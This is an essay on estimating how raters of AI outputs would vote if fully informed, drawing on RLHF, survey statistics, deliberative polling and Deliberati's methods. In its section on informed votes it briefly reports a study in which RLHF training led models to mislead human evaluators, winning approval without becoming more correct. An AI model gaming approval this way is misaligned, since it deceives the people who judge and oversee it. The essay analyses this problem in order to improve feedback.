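# Counterfactual consensus: estimating the judgements raters would reach with full information

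## First votes, informed votes and the truth

People who rate the outputs of AI models usually vote with whatever they know at the time. Counterfactual consensus (a descriptive phrase, not an established term) is the judgement that the same people would reach as a group if each had first considered every available argument for and against the output. This judgement matters because developers train AI models on people's votes, and a model trained on hasty votes learns to produce outputs that appeal to hasty voters. Nobody can brief every voter on every output, so anyone who wants the informed judgement has to estimate it.

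Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether a congestion charge reduced traffic in a certain city. One replies in three fluent paragraphs, states that traffic fell by a fifth, and links to a page on the city council's website. The other gives a shorter, more hesitant reply with no figure. Most raters pick the first. Then one of them opens the link and finds instructions for paying the charge but no traffic figures. On learning this, some raters would switch, but others might not, because they liked the explanation and never cared much about the number.

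Real votes show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models with web search and choose the better response. Voters tended to favour responses with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it, then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly equal coefficients, 0.29 and 0.27. The analysis is correlational, and nobody showed the voters which citations were irrelevant, so the data cannot distinguish a voter who mistook an irrelevant citation for support from one who noticed and did not mind.

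### How votes train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns votes like these into a training signal. Raters choose between a language model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This lets the reward model replace the raters for outputs that no person reads.

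The method predates today's chatbots. In the experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of film clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked which they preferred. They could also call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. The paper assumes that each option has a hidden reward $r$ and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends on it exponentially:

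$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of one unit gives A about a 73% chance. Training selects the rewards whose predictions best fit the recorded choices. $r(A)$ is high if people choose A for any reason, even a link that only looks like evidence, because the formula has no term for quality. The paper allows for raters' mistakes, but as a constant rate of error, so the model cannot distinguish a mistake that most raters make in the same direction from a preference.

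*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as part of post-training, which is everything that follows the initial large-scale training on mostly web text. Some related methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the preference data. That changes little here, since these methods still learn from raters' votes. Human votes also remain in use. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks.

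Developers commonly test a reward model by its agreement with human votes held out of training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this test cannot reveal distortion caused by sustained strain on raters if the held-out votes come from the same strained raters. The same reasoning applies to raters who lack information. A reward model could predict uninformed votes perfectly and pass every such test, yet still poorly predict how the raters would vote with full information.

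### The target

Let $V_i(S)$ be the vote of rater $i$ after considering the set of arguments $S$, with 1 for a vote in favour of the output and 0 for a vote against. An argument is any statement that someone offers for or against the output, including a critique that a model wrote. If $S$ is empty, $V_i(\varnothing)$ is the first vote, which the rater gives with only the information at hand. If $S$ contains every argument (call that set $A$), $V_i(A)$ is the informed vote. The informed share is the average informed vote over a named group $G$ of $n$ raters:

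$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in G} V_i(A)$$

Hearing more arguments does not always bring a rater closer to the informed vote. Suppose seven of ten raters first vote for the smooth answer about traffic. A critic reports that the cited page has no traffic figures, and four of the seven switch, which leaves three in favour. Then somebody finds that the page links to an annual report that contains the figure, and three switch back, so the informed share is 0.6. A researcher who stopped after the critique would have reported 0.3, which is further from the informed share than the first-vote share of 0.7.

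The group of raters must be specified because a different group can give a different answer, even with identical information. Search Arena's voters, for instance, are users of one website who chose to vote, and Miroyan and colleagues warn that these voters may not represent the wider population.

The notation also treats $S$ as a set, which assumes that the order of the arguments makes no difference, although psychologists have found that order and wording do sway people. More basically, it assumes that the rater has a vote to find, and the rater may not have one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies to raters the old survey-research finding that people asked the same question months apart often answer almost at random, because they never had an opinion. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed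 the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

The idea of an informed vote still holds, but $V_i(S)$ is often better read as a probability than as a fixed yes or no. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. If a rater's first vote was random, the arguments create a preference rather than correct one. No number of arguments will help if one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, because the two are answering different questions. In that case, the question needs to be rewritten.

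### Would, should and true

An estimate of the informed vote predicts what people would conclude, which can differ from what they ought to conclude. Deliberati's *Distributed Bayesian Reasoning* illustrates this difference with a murder trial. The essay proposes a way to combine discussions that no single person could follow in full. It imagines a group member, the meta-reasoner, who learns what every subgroup learned. In the trial, the jurors who accept the DNA evidence vote guilty. A separate jury then hears that the laboratory technician was drunk, and rejects the evidence.

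Some of the jurors who voted guilty might do so again after hearing about the technician, perhaps just because they found the defendant unsympathetic. Their informed vote is then still guilty. Deliberati holds that the defendant should go free, because both sides had a fair chance to give their reasons and any reason a juror kept back should not count. That is a claim about what the jurors ought to conclude from the reasons they gave. Deliberati's essay begins with what people would believe if they knew more and ends with what a group should believe, without distinguishing the two. They match only if people's stated reasons are their real ones. Predicting how people would vote therefore requires counting the stubborn jurors, whereas holding people to their stated reasons requires leaving them out. The same choice arises with a rater who claims to reward accuracy but actually rewards a confident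 tone.

An informed vote can still be wrong. A drunken technician does not make the defendant innocent, and Deliberati states that its method does not determine what is true. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF training raised human approval by 6.0% to 9.4% on question answering and by 14.3% on programming, while correctness barely rose. Evaluators also accepted wrong outputs more often after the training. These were first votes, so the result does not show how far good counterarguments would have closed the gap between approval and correctness.

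For some of what raters judge, though, there may be no truth independent of the rater. Miroyan and colleagues decline to treat the winning response as objectively correct, since only the user knows what the question was for. A single vote mixes matters of fact, such as whether traffic fell by a fifth, with judgements that are not factual in the same way, such as whether the answer explained things at the right level for this reader.

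### What "full information" covers

"Every available argument" includes only the arguments that people in the discussion have offered, and a rater who has heard them all counts as fully informed. If nobody has opened the link in the traffic example, there is no argument about it, and the informed vote may be identical to the first. The set $A$ can also contain false statements that nobody has rebutted.

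In a more demanding sense, full information means all the evidence that exists, including evidence no one has cited. For example, the council may hold traffic counts that settle the question. Raters who saw them might vote quite differently from raters who had heard every argument made so far, but votes cast in a discussion that never mentioned the counts give little basis for estimating how.

Even the counts may not be enough, since traffic varies with the season and with roadworks, and a rater who has all the tables can misread them. One could therefore ask how the rater would vote if they also had the skill to assess the evidence. In the notation, this changes the function $V_i$ and leaves $S$ alone, because the question is now what a more capable version of the rater would say, rather than what the same rater would say after hearing more. Deliberati does not go this far. Its simulated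 reasoner is more informed than the average person but no more intelligent, and draws only the inferences that the average person would draw.

Whether the informed vote is more accurate than the first vote can depend on what "informed" means. If a critic argues confidently but wrongly that seasonal variation explains the whole fall in traffic, unskilled raters who hear the critic may abandon a correct answer. If "informed" means having heard all the arguments made, their informed vote is then worse than their first vote, and a method that estimates it perfectly will reproduce the error.

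### The deliberative poll

Survey researchers faced the same problem decades earlier. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988, according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. The organisers first interview a random sample of the public. Those who agree to take part receive a briefing document with the main arguments on each side, then meet, typically for a weekend, to talk in small moderated groups and question experts and politicians with opposing views. At the end, the participants answer the original questions again. Many polls also question a separate random sample that does not deliberate, so that the organisers can distinguish the effect of the weekend from that of the news, as Fishkin and Luskin explain in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (2005).

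Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, in *Considered Opinions*, describe the first such event, which was about crime and took place in Manchester in April 1994. Of the 869 people interviewed, 301 attended, and they spent a little over eleven hours in session. The purpose was to find out what the public would think if it thought harder and knew more.

In the notation above, the poll records $V_i(\varnothing)$ and $V_i(S)$ for the same people, which is rare and valuable. Fishkin and Luskin ask that the discussion cover all points of view held by significant portions of the population, and that reasonably accurate facts support the arguments. Advisory boards typically check the briefing. Fishkin recounts in *Nation in a Room* that the document for an Australian poll on becoming a republic went through 19 drafts. So $S$ is meant to contain the arguments people actually make, minus those based on inaccurate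 facts, and it omits any decisive fact that nobody has noticed. Luskin and colleagues also distinguish the information participants gain over the weekend from gains in involvement and thought, and all three may move a vote.

Some political scientists doubt that estimating informed judgements is necessary. Some argue that people use cues and rules of thumb to reach roughly the opinions they would hold if they were well informed. Others make the weaker claim that individuals' errors cancel out across the population. If either claim held for raters, their first votes would be good enough. Fishkin and Luskin answer that well over half of the policy questions in their polls showed a significant net shift, which cancelling errors would not produce. Cancellation seems even less likely for votes on AI outputs, because a liking for irrelevant citations pushes many votes towards answers with more links.

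Others worry that people who deliberate in a group change their minds because of the majority, not the arguments. That would matter a lot here, since $V_i(S)$ is supposed to reflect arguments alone. Fishkin and Luskin found that the participants who ended up knowing the most accounted for a disproportionate share of the net change. This fits learning better than conformity, although both may have contributed.

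Acting on opinions that most people do not hold needs a justification. Fishkin gives the example of a legislator whose constituents want to cut foreign aid because they wrongly believe it is one of the largest items in the budget. She could follow their wishes, do what she thinks is right, or do what they would support if they were well informed. A developer who trains a model on raters' votes has similar options. Fishkin notes that Edmund Burke chose the third when he told the electors of Bristol that they would agree with him if they knew what he knew. But any politician or developer can say that, so the claim needs a procedure that could prove it wrong. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, use deliberative polls as a standard for how chatbots influence opinion. They value the polls for a related reason, which is that people can accept the process as legitimate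 without agreeing in advance on which way opinions should move.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, observe that the argument for deliberative polls is "fundamentally counterfactual", because the public's considered judgement is that of a hypothetical, better-informed public. They add that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it, and would treat such results as a compass rather than a fixed point. Pollsters observe the participants' second vote directly. The counterfactual step is to infer how people who did not take part would have voted if they had, and random sampling supports that inference. Ratings of AI outputs seldom have this support, because most raters never hear the argument that might have changed their vote, and those who do were rarely selected at random to hear it.

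## Estimating informed votes from the raters who saw an argument

The obvious place to look for informed votes is among the raters who have already heard the argument. Deliberati begins there, with invented figures for a murder trial that the public discusses online. A thousand users vote on whether the defendant is guilty. Someone then submits the argument that she signed a confession, and 150 of the thousand also vote on whether they believe she did. A small number of the 150 change their verdict after this second vote. The final votes are:

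| | Not guilty | Guilty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not vote on the confession | 455 | 395 | 850 |
| Rejected the confession | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Accepted the confession | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All users | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The public as a whole splits evenly, but 105 of the 150 people who voted on the confession (70%) vote guilty. Deliberati counts all 150 as informed, including the 50 who think there was no confession, because each has at least had the chance to consider it. The other 850 may never have heard of it. The confession is the only argument in the discussion, so an informed vote is one cast after considering it, and 70% is an estimate of the share who would vote guilty if everyone had done so.

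The law of total probability gives the same figure in two parts. Two-thirds of the informed users accept the confession, and 80% of those vote guilty. One-third reject it, and 50% of those vote guilty:

$$P(\text{guilty})=0.8\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.5\times\tfrac{1}{3}=0.7$$

Counting users directly was quicker, but the formula separates how many users believe in the confession from how much that belief affects the verdict. One can then change the first without changing the second. If only a fifth of the informed users believed in the confession, the formula would give 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 56%. Deliberati relies on this kind of substitution when nobody has seen every argument.

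### Users who chose to look

The 150 users who chose to vote on the confession may already have differed from the other 850, since people who suspect a defendant might well be keener to read about her confession. Suppose that 90 of the 150 had first voted guilty, so that the argument raised their guilty share from 60% to 70%. The other 850 saw nothing new, so their 395 guilty votes are unchanged, and the initial guilty share among all 1,000 users was 48.5%. If the confession would have moved everyone by the same ten points, the informed share is 58.5% rather than 70%.

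The difference is selection bias, the error that arises because raters who saw an argument already differed from those who did not. Write $b$ for the argument about the confession, and let $T$ be 1 for a rater who saw it and 0 for one who did not. The gap between the two groups' recorded votes is then the sum of two terms:

$$E[V(\{b\})-V(\varnothing)\mid T=1]+\Big(E[V(\varnothing)\mid T=1]-E[V(\varnothing)\mid T=0]\Big)$$

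The first term is the effect of the argument on the users who saw it, and the second is the difference that already existed between them and the other users. In the example, 70% of the users who saw the argument vote guilty, compared with 46.5% of the rest. The argument accounts for 10 points of this 23.5-point gap, and the pre-existing difference accounts for the other 13.5.

The figure of 90 is a supposition, and the table cannot confirm it because it records only final votes. Still, Deliberati's account of the trial suggests some selection. If the 150 had started out like everyone else, about 35 of them, nearly a quarter, would have had to switch to guilty to bring the total to 105. That is hard to reconcile with "a small number". Deliberati acknowledges that a small or biased sample may not reflect what the average person believes, but its follow-up article addresses only small samples.

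We can infer very little about the informed share from the table alone. After hearing about the confession, all 850 of the other users might vote guilty, or none might, so the share could be anywhere from 10.5% to 95.5%. If a confession never makes anyone less willing to convict, the lower limit rises to 50%. Any narrower range requires an assumption about how people who never saw the argument would have reacted to it. The division into informed and uninformed users is also rough. Some of the 850 may have read about the confession in a newspaper, and others may have read the argument on the platform without voting on it.

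### Votes before and after, and weights

The 58.5% estimate takes the first-vote share of the whole group and adds the average change among the $m$ raters who saw the argument:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in G}V_i(\varnothing)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,T_i=1}\big[V_i(\{b\})-V_i(\varnothing)\big]$$

To use this formula, a platform has to record one vote before the argument appears and another afterwards, and nothing else can have influenced the votes in between. If a newspaper covers the trial that week, the change in votes reflects the coverage as well as the argument. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting the change over the same period among people who did not see the argument.

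The assumption that everyone else would have moved by the same amount is harder to defend. People who seek out an argument may be unusually open to persuasion, or they may have already made up their minds. Collecting first votes might also affect the second ones, because some people would rather defend their first vote than change it.

Weighting uses the same votes but makes a different assumption. It counts each rater who saw the argument as standing for similar raters who did not. If $e(x)$ is the probability that a rater with characteristics $x$ saw the argument, the estimate is

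$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,T_i=1}\frac{V_i(\{b\})}{e(x_i)}$$

Suppose the first vote is the only characteristic used for weighting. Of the 485 users who first voted guilty, 90 saw the argument, so each of them counts for about 5.4 people. Of the 515 who first voted not guilty, 60 saw it, so each counts for about 8.6. If all 90 stand by their verdict and 15 of the 60 switch, the weighted total is about 614 guilty votes, or 61.4%. This is about three points above the earlier estimate, which used the same data, because weighting assumes that a quarter of all the users who first voted not guilty would switch. The earlier estimate added ten points, which assumes that the average would rise equally among users who saw the argument and those who didn't. We can't tell from the votes which assumption is right.

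Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state three conditions under which we can infer from recorded preferences how people would have responded to something else. The paper applies these conditions to the prompts and responses that raters see, but they also apply to arguments. Consistency requires each recorded vote to be the vote that the rater would give in that situation, whether or not it included the argument. Unconfoundedness requires that, among raters with the same recorded characteristics, whether a rater saw the argument is unrelated to how they would vote with or without it. Positivity requires every kind of rater to have had some chance of seeing the argument.

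In their example of a violation, some users are medical experts and others are untrained. The experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to like such answers. A reward model trained on these votes without data on who cast them may predict that people in general like jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar would estimate preferences separately for each level of expertise, and they say they know of no earlier work on preference learning that addressed this kind of confounding. Experts are probably also more likely to open a technical critique and to understand it. Weighting can correct for that if the platform records who is an expert and at least some untrained users opened the critique too.

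Weighting cannot correct the estimate if no untrained user opened the argument. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a rater who had a 1% chance of seeing an argument counts as 100 people, so one unusual vote can shift the result. Unconfoundedness is a harder problem because we cannot tell from the data whether it holds. In the trial, the 60 sceptics who looked at the confession may have been the ones who were already less sure. If so, fewer than a quarter of the remaining sceptics would switch, and 61.4% is too high.

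Ratings of AI outputs are also sparse. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that often at most one user scores a given pair of responses. A developer therefore cannot estimate who would have seen each argument about each output, and has to pool similar cases, such as all critiques that report an irrelevant citation. Pooling has its own positivity condition, which is that the relevant features must occur in different combinations. If only long answers attract critiques of their citations, the votes contain no direct evidence of how raters would react to the same critique of a short answer.

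### Random assignment

A platform can avoid guessing at these probabilities by setting them itself. If it shows an argument to a random selection of raters, the selection is unrelated to how anyone would vote, and the plain average among those raters estimates the informed share:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,T_i=1}V_i(\{b\})$$

If the 150 users in the trial had been picked at random, the same counts would have given a sound estimate of 70%, with a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way.

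The lottery determines who receives an argument, but not who reads it. Suppose a platform shows a critique to 500 randomly chosen raters and withholds it from 500 others. Approval of the output is 54% in the first group and 60% in the second, but only 300 of the first 500 read the critique. Comparing those 300 with everyone else would bring back selection bias, because they chose to read it. The full groups are still comparable, and their approval differs by six points. If the critique affects only people who read it, it lowers approval among readers by an average of 6 divided by 0.6, or ten points. We still don't know how the other 200 would have reacted, and the informed share includes them. Paying raters to read the critique and checking that they did would help more than any statistical correction.

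Random assignment can also fail when raters talk to each other. On a public forum, someone who sees the argument may repeat it to people from whom the platform meant to withhold it, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Testing also becomes harder when there are several arguments. Ten arguments have 1,024 possible combinations, and few platforms could test them all. The informed vote depends only on the complete set, so if the arguments are short enough, a platform could instead show all of them to one random sample.

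### Small samples

Sometimes only a handful of raters have seen an argument. If one user accepts the confession and votes guilty, the raw estimate among users who accept it is 100%, which nobody should believe. Deliberati's *Bayesian Averaging* pulls such estimates towards a prior guess. With $z$ votes in favour out of $N$, the adjusted estimate is

$$\frac{\omega(\kappa-2)+1+z}{\kappa+N}$$

where $\omega$ is the prior guess and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the formula holds to it. Strictly, $\omega$ is the most likely value under the prior, not the average. With $\omega$ at 80%, $\kappa$ at 10 and no votes at all, the formula gives 74%.

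To estimate how users who accept the confession would vote, Deliberati first calculates a prior from the 900 users who did not accept it. Combining their votes with an assumed history in which users accept 80% of claims gives a prior of 46.96% for the 100 who did. Using all 1,000 users would count those 100 twice. With $\kappa$ at 10, the estimate falls from the raw 80% to 77.05%. Applying the same adjustment to the users who reject the confession, and leaving the two-thirds unchanged, lowers the overall figure from 70% to about 68%. The correction is much larger for the lone user, whose 100% becomes about 52%.

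The choice of $\kappa$ should reflect how much arguments have changed people's minds in the past. Deliberati points out that having many votes on the verdict doesn't justify a high $\kappa$, because those votes show what people thought without the argument, not how strongly arguments influence them. If arguments on a platform often change many minds, $\kappa$ should be low so that a few new votes count for more.

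Shrinkage corrects for having too few raters, but it doesn't correct for selection bias. If 150,000 users had voted instead of 150, with the same selection bias, the adjusted estimate would be almost exactly 70%. It would still be wrong, but it would look more certain because it was based on more votes.

### Enlightened preferences

Opinion surveys rarely record which arguments a person has heard, so political scientists have used general political knowledge as a substitute. They call the resulting estimates enlightened preferences. Bartels's *Uninformed votes* (1996) applied the method to six American presidential elections, and Althaus's *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998) applied it to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American election surveys.

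The method starts with a regression. Let $x_i$ hold a person's demographic characteristics, such as age, income, religion and region, and let $k_i$ be a knowledge score from 0 to 1. A typical model for a choice between two options is

$$P(V_i=1)=\Phi\big(\alpha+\beta^{\top}x_i+k_i(\gamma+\delta^{\top}x_i)\big)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability. The term with $\delta$ lets knowledge affect different people differently, so that it can push union members towards one candidate and business owners towards the other. After fitting the model, the researcher sets everyone's knowledge score to 1, leaves their demographics alone, and averages the predictions:

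$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Phi\big(\alpha+\gamma+(\beta+\delta)^{\top}x_i\big)$$

In effect, the method uses the votes of well-informed retired homeowners in the South to estimate how less informed ones would vote if they knew more. It doesn't require anyone to have changed their mind during the survey.

Bartels found that voters' lack of knowledge affected the result even though they relied on cues and some of their errors cancelled out. Althaus likewise concluded that low and uneven knowledge often causes surveys to misrepresent the mix of voices in a society. But the findings depend on the model. When other researchers extended it to include the decision whether to vote, greater knowledge mainly raised turnout, and the few votes that changed largely cancelled out.

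The knowledge score is a weak measure of full information. Bartels used a subjective rating of how informed each person was, while most later researchers used short quizzes about office-holders and party positions. Cardiff University's *How to vote well* (2019), which introduces an online calculator of this kind for British voters, defends the quizzes. It argues that some of the questions matter directly to an informed choice, and that people who know obscure facts about politics probably know many relevant ones too. That may be true on average, but Althaus's later book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, quotes a definition by the political theorist Jane Mansbridge that includes the hindsight people would have after living with the consequences of each option, which no quiz measures. A general score would also miss the specific facts that matter for a chatbot's answer. A transport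 expert who never opened the link about the congestion charge would score well without knowing that the page has no traffic figures.

A more serious objection is that the knowledge score may reflect traits the survey did not measure. Suppose raters choose between a cautious answer and a confident one. Among careful people, 90% prefer the cautious answer, compared with 40% of everyone else, and knowledge does not affect either group's preference. Half the raters score high on a knowledge test, and 80% of these are careful people, compared with 20% of the low scorers. As a result, 80% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers prefer the cautious answer, or 65% overall. If the survey does not measure carefulness, the regression attributes the gap to knowledge and predicts that 80% would prefer the cautious answer if everyone were informed, when the correct figure is still 65%.

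Some evidence supports this worry. Teenagers with stronger cognitive skills know more about politics later in life, whether or not they go to college, so a knowledge score partly measures ability. The usual statistical check for an effect of information also seems too easy to pass. In American election surveys from 1992 to 2008, replacing the knowledge score with the number of adults in the household significantly improved the model's fit in three of the five elections, though household size should have little to do with anyone's choice of president. A better fit is therefore poor evidence that information caused the difference, although this does not show that knowledge is irrelevant.

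A reader of the Cardiff University article suggested adding people's core values to the model. That would help if people form their values before they learn about an issue, because the model would then compare people who want the same things. But if learning about an issue changes people's values, holding values constant removes part of the effect the researcher wants to estimate. A survey that interviews each person once cannot distinguish these possibilities. Experiments that give facts to randomly chosen people can reveal more, though attitudes changed in some experiments but not in others. Deliberative polls record real changes of mind, so another test would be to fit the regression to the first interviews and see whether it predicts the last ones.

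Another reader of the same article worried about manipulation. The result depends on which characteristics define a person's group, and an unscrupulous designer could try thousands of versions and publish the one with the preferred outcome. A developer who estimated raters' informed votes this way would have the same freedom, and could limit it by committing to a model before seeing its predictions. The article's own case for accuracy is weak. It defends the estimates as useful because informing oneself is slow and may not succeed, but that reason would apply equally to a quick model that was wrong.

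### Correcting for position and earlier votes

Some of what influences a vote is not an argument at all. People see answers at the top of a page more often, and they tend to agree with votes that others have already given. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, estimate how people would vote on an answer if it had appeared in a different position with a different record of earlier votes. Their method, Counterfactual Voting Adjustment (CVA), treats the probability of a positive vote as

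$$P(V=1)=\operatorname{sigmoid}\left(q+\lambda R+\nu L+\frac{\beta}{1+D}\right)$$

The sigmoid function again turns a number into a probability. $R$ is the share of earlier votes that were positive, $L$ is the answer's length relative to others, and $D$ is its rank on the page, with 1 at the top. The remaining influence, $q$, represents the answer's quality. Once the model has learned these quantities from the sequence of votes, CVA averages the model's predictions over the positions and vote records found across the site, keeping the text fixed.

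In a toy example, two answers each receive three positive votes, but one is always ranked first and the other second. A plain count scores them equally, but CVA gives the second-ranked answer a quality of 0.486 and the first-ranked one 0.466, because answers further down the page are less likely to receive votes. CVA also gives extra weight to votes that go against the majority. An answer with three positive votes followed by three negative ones scores −0.146, and one whose votes alternate scores −0.118, although both have a net total of zero.

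The real data came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. Liu and colleagues used the 120 largest communities in a release from October 2022 and kept only questions with at least five answers. Once the asker accepted an answer, the researchers discarded later votes on it, partly because the site had pinned accepted answers to the top. They compared CVA with the site's ranking by net votes and with an earlier model, the Chinese Voting Process, which corrects for the influence of earlier votes but not for position.

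Nobody knows the true quality of these answers, so Liu and colleagues used the sentiment of users' comments and a helpfulness score from the language model GPT-4o as substitutes. They measured rank correlation with GPT-4o's scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the politics community, it was 0.08 for net votes, 0.21 for the earlier model and 0.26 for CVA. Leaving ties aside, 0.26 means CVA and GPT-4o put about 63% of pairs of answers in the same order. Across the 120 communities, CVA beat both alternatives in 74% to 78% of cases, depending on the measure.

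This is a fairly consistent improvement over raw votes, but the agreement is still weak and the evidence has gaps. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt to have GPT-4o rate both the comments' sentiment and the answer's helpfulness in light of those comments, so the two substitutes are not independent. In the community that discusses the rules of a programming-puzzle site, CVA matched comment sentiment less well than net votes did (0.107 against 0.166), although Liu and colleagues write in the paper's text that CVA had the highest correlation in all eight communities they report in detail. Their significance tests compare CVA with net votes but not with the earlier model. CVA also recovered known quality well from simulated votes, but they generated those votes with CVA's own equation, so the test shows that the method works if its assumptions are true.

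CVA makes strong assumptions, including that length is the only feature that affects both an answer's standing on the page and the next vote. Quality presumably affects both too, since a good answer would have earned its earlier good votes for the same reason it earns them now. Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation their assumption that quality affects only the next vote. Estimating a separate $q$ for each answer may reduce the problem, but nobody can tell how much from the votes alone.

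Even a perfect version of CVA would not estimate the informed vote. Let $V_i(S;d,m)$ be rater $i$'s vote when the answer is at rank $d$ with a record $m$ of earlier votes. CVA changes $d$ and $m$ but leaves $S$ fixed, whereas estimating the informed vote requires changing $S$. If the answer about the congestion charge had been at the top of the page, CVA could discount the votes the answer got because of its position, but the remaining votes would still come from people who had not opened the link.

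The correction might even take an estimate further from the informed vote. A rater who sees that forty traffic engineers have voted an answer down has evidence against it, and may be right to follow them. CVA removes that influence along with conformity, because its equation includes only the share of positive votes, not who cast them or why. A developer training on corrected votes would have to decide whether to keep this kind of evidence.

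A platform that logs positions and page views could still use them to estimate each rater's chance of having read a critique, which is the $e(x)$ that weighting requires, because a critique's position on the page affects who reads it. The Stack Exchange data would not be enough for this, because they don't record people who read an answer and did not vote.

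## Joining groups that each heard part of the case

Weighting and random assignment both need some raters who have seen all the arguments, and in a long discussion there may be nobody who has. If each argument reaches 15% of users, as the one about the confession did, and reading one doesn't affect the chance of reading another, then only about one user in 13,000 will have read all the arguments in a discussion with five. Deliberati proposes combining the votes of groups that each heard a different part of the case, so that nobody needs to have heard all of it.

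It does this with the meta-reasoner, its imagined group member. Deliberati's *The Meta-Reasoner* defines this person as someone who starts with the participants' average beliefs and adds the beliefs of every sub-jury, a smaller group that has discussed one particular claim. When these beliefs conflict, as they do over the DNA evidence in the trial with the drunken technician, the meta-reasoner adopts the sub-jury's view because the sub-jury knew more about that claim. The meta-reasoner then reconsiders the verdict.

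### Carrying a belief from one group to another

Among the 150 users who voted on the confession in the online trial, 80% of those who accepted it voted guilty, compared with 50% of those who rejected it. Suppose that a second group of ten users discusses only the confession, and someone claims that the signature is a forgery. All ten accept this claim, and only one still believes that the defendant signed. Nobody in the first group has heard the claim.

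Deliberati takes the belief about the confession from the second group, and the connection between the confession and the verdict from the first. Let $A$ now stand for the claim that the defendant is guilty and $B$ for the claim that she signed a confession, and let $h$ be the meta-reasoner's degree of belief. Then

$$h(A)=P(A\mid B)\,h(B)+P(A\mid \neg B)\,(1-h(B))$$

With $h(B)$ at 0.1, this gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 53%. The estimate has fallen from 70%, although no user has voted on the verdict after hearing about both the confession and the forgery.

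Deliberati's *Relevance and Corelevance* identifies this as Jeffrey's rule, a standard way to update on evidence that makes a claim more or less likely without settling it. With the trial's figures, the rule simplifies to $h(A)=0.5+0.3\,h(B)$, where 0.3 is what Deliberati calls the relevance of the confession to the verdict. The forgery lowers belief in the confession by about 57 points, from two-thirds to a tenth, which lowers the guilty share by 0.3 × 57, or 17 points. To persuade people, an argument must also contain something they don't already believe. Deliberati's *A Bayesian Account of Argumentation* gives the example of recommending a job candidate because he has a pulse, which is highly relevant but persuades nobody because everyone already assumed it.

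If one of the ten users accepts the confession, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 2% to 40%, but the factor of 0.3 narrows the range for the verdict to roughly 51% to 62%. The larger uncertainty comes from the 50 users in the first group who rejected the confession. Their 50% guilty rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, and it now receives 90% of the weight, up from a third before anyone mentioned the forgery.

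### Counter-arguments and long threads

Someone defending the accused could also concede that she signed a confession but point out that she later retracted it. To handle this, Deliberati borrows from the Toulmin model of argument, which distinguishes a premise from the warrant that connects it to the conclusion. Here the premise is that she signed, and the unstated warrant is something like "people who confess are usually guilty". The forgery is a premise argument because it casts doubt on whether she signed, while the retraction is a warrant argument because it casts doubt on whether signing shows guilt.

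The same distinction applies to the chatbot's claim that the congestion charge worked because traffic fell by a fifth. A critic can question the premise by reporting that the cited page has no traffic figures, or the warrant by saying that the fall came in August, when traffic always falls.

The retraction should only matter to people who believe there was a confession. Deliberati therefore counts users as informed if they reject the confession, or if they accept it and have also voted on the retraction, $C$. The formula becomes

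$$h(A)=P(A\mid\neg B)(1-h(B))+h(B)\big[P(A\mid B,\neg C)(1-h(C))+P(A\mid B,C)\,h(C)\big]$$

In Deliberati's invented data, 50% of users who reject the confession vote guilty. Among users who accept it, the guilty share is 80% for those who reject the retraction and 65% for those who accept it. Suppose the sub-juries leave belief in the confession at 80% and belief in the retraction at 60%. The estimate is then

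$$0.5\times0.2+0.8\times(0.8\times0.4+0.65\times0.6)=0.668$$

Without the retraction it would have been 74%. A platform that misclassified the retraction as a premise argument would miss this drop of about seven points. It would ask a sub-jury whether the defendant signed the confession, and the sub-jury would presumably say yes, because a retraction usually implies that the defendant did confess.

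A prosecutor might reply that guilty people always say they are innocent, and the defence might reply to that. Each reply in such a thread accepts the earlier premises, at least for the sake of argument, so we can calculate the result from the end of the thread backwards. Let $B_1,\dots,B_n$ be the premises in order, and let $f_k$ be the estimated guilty share among people who accept the first $k$ of them. Then

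$$f_n=P(A\mid B_1,\dots,B_n)$$

$$f_k=\big(1-h(B_{k+1})\big)\,P(A\mid B_1,\dots,B_k,\neg B_{k+1})+h(B_{k+1})\,f_{k+1}$$

and $h(A)=f_0$. Each $h(B_k)$ comes from the same calculation applied to the thread beneath $B_k$. The process stops at any claim that nobody has argued about, where $h$ is simply the share of voters who accept the claim.

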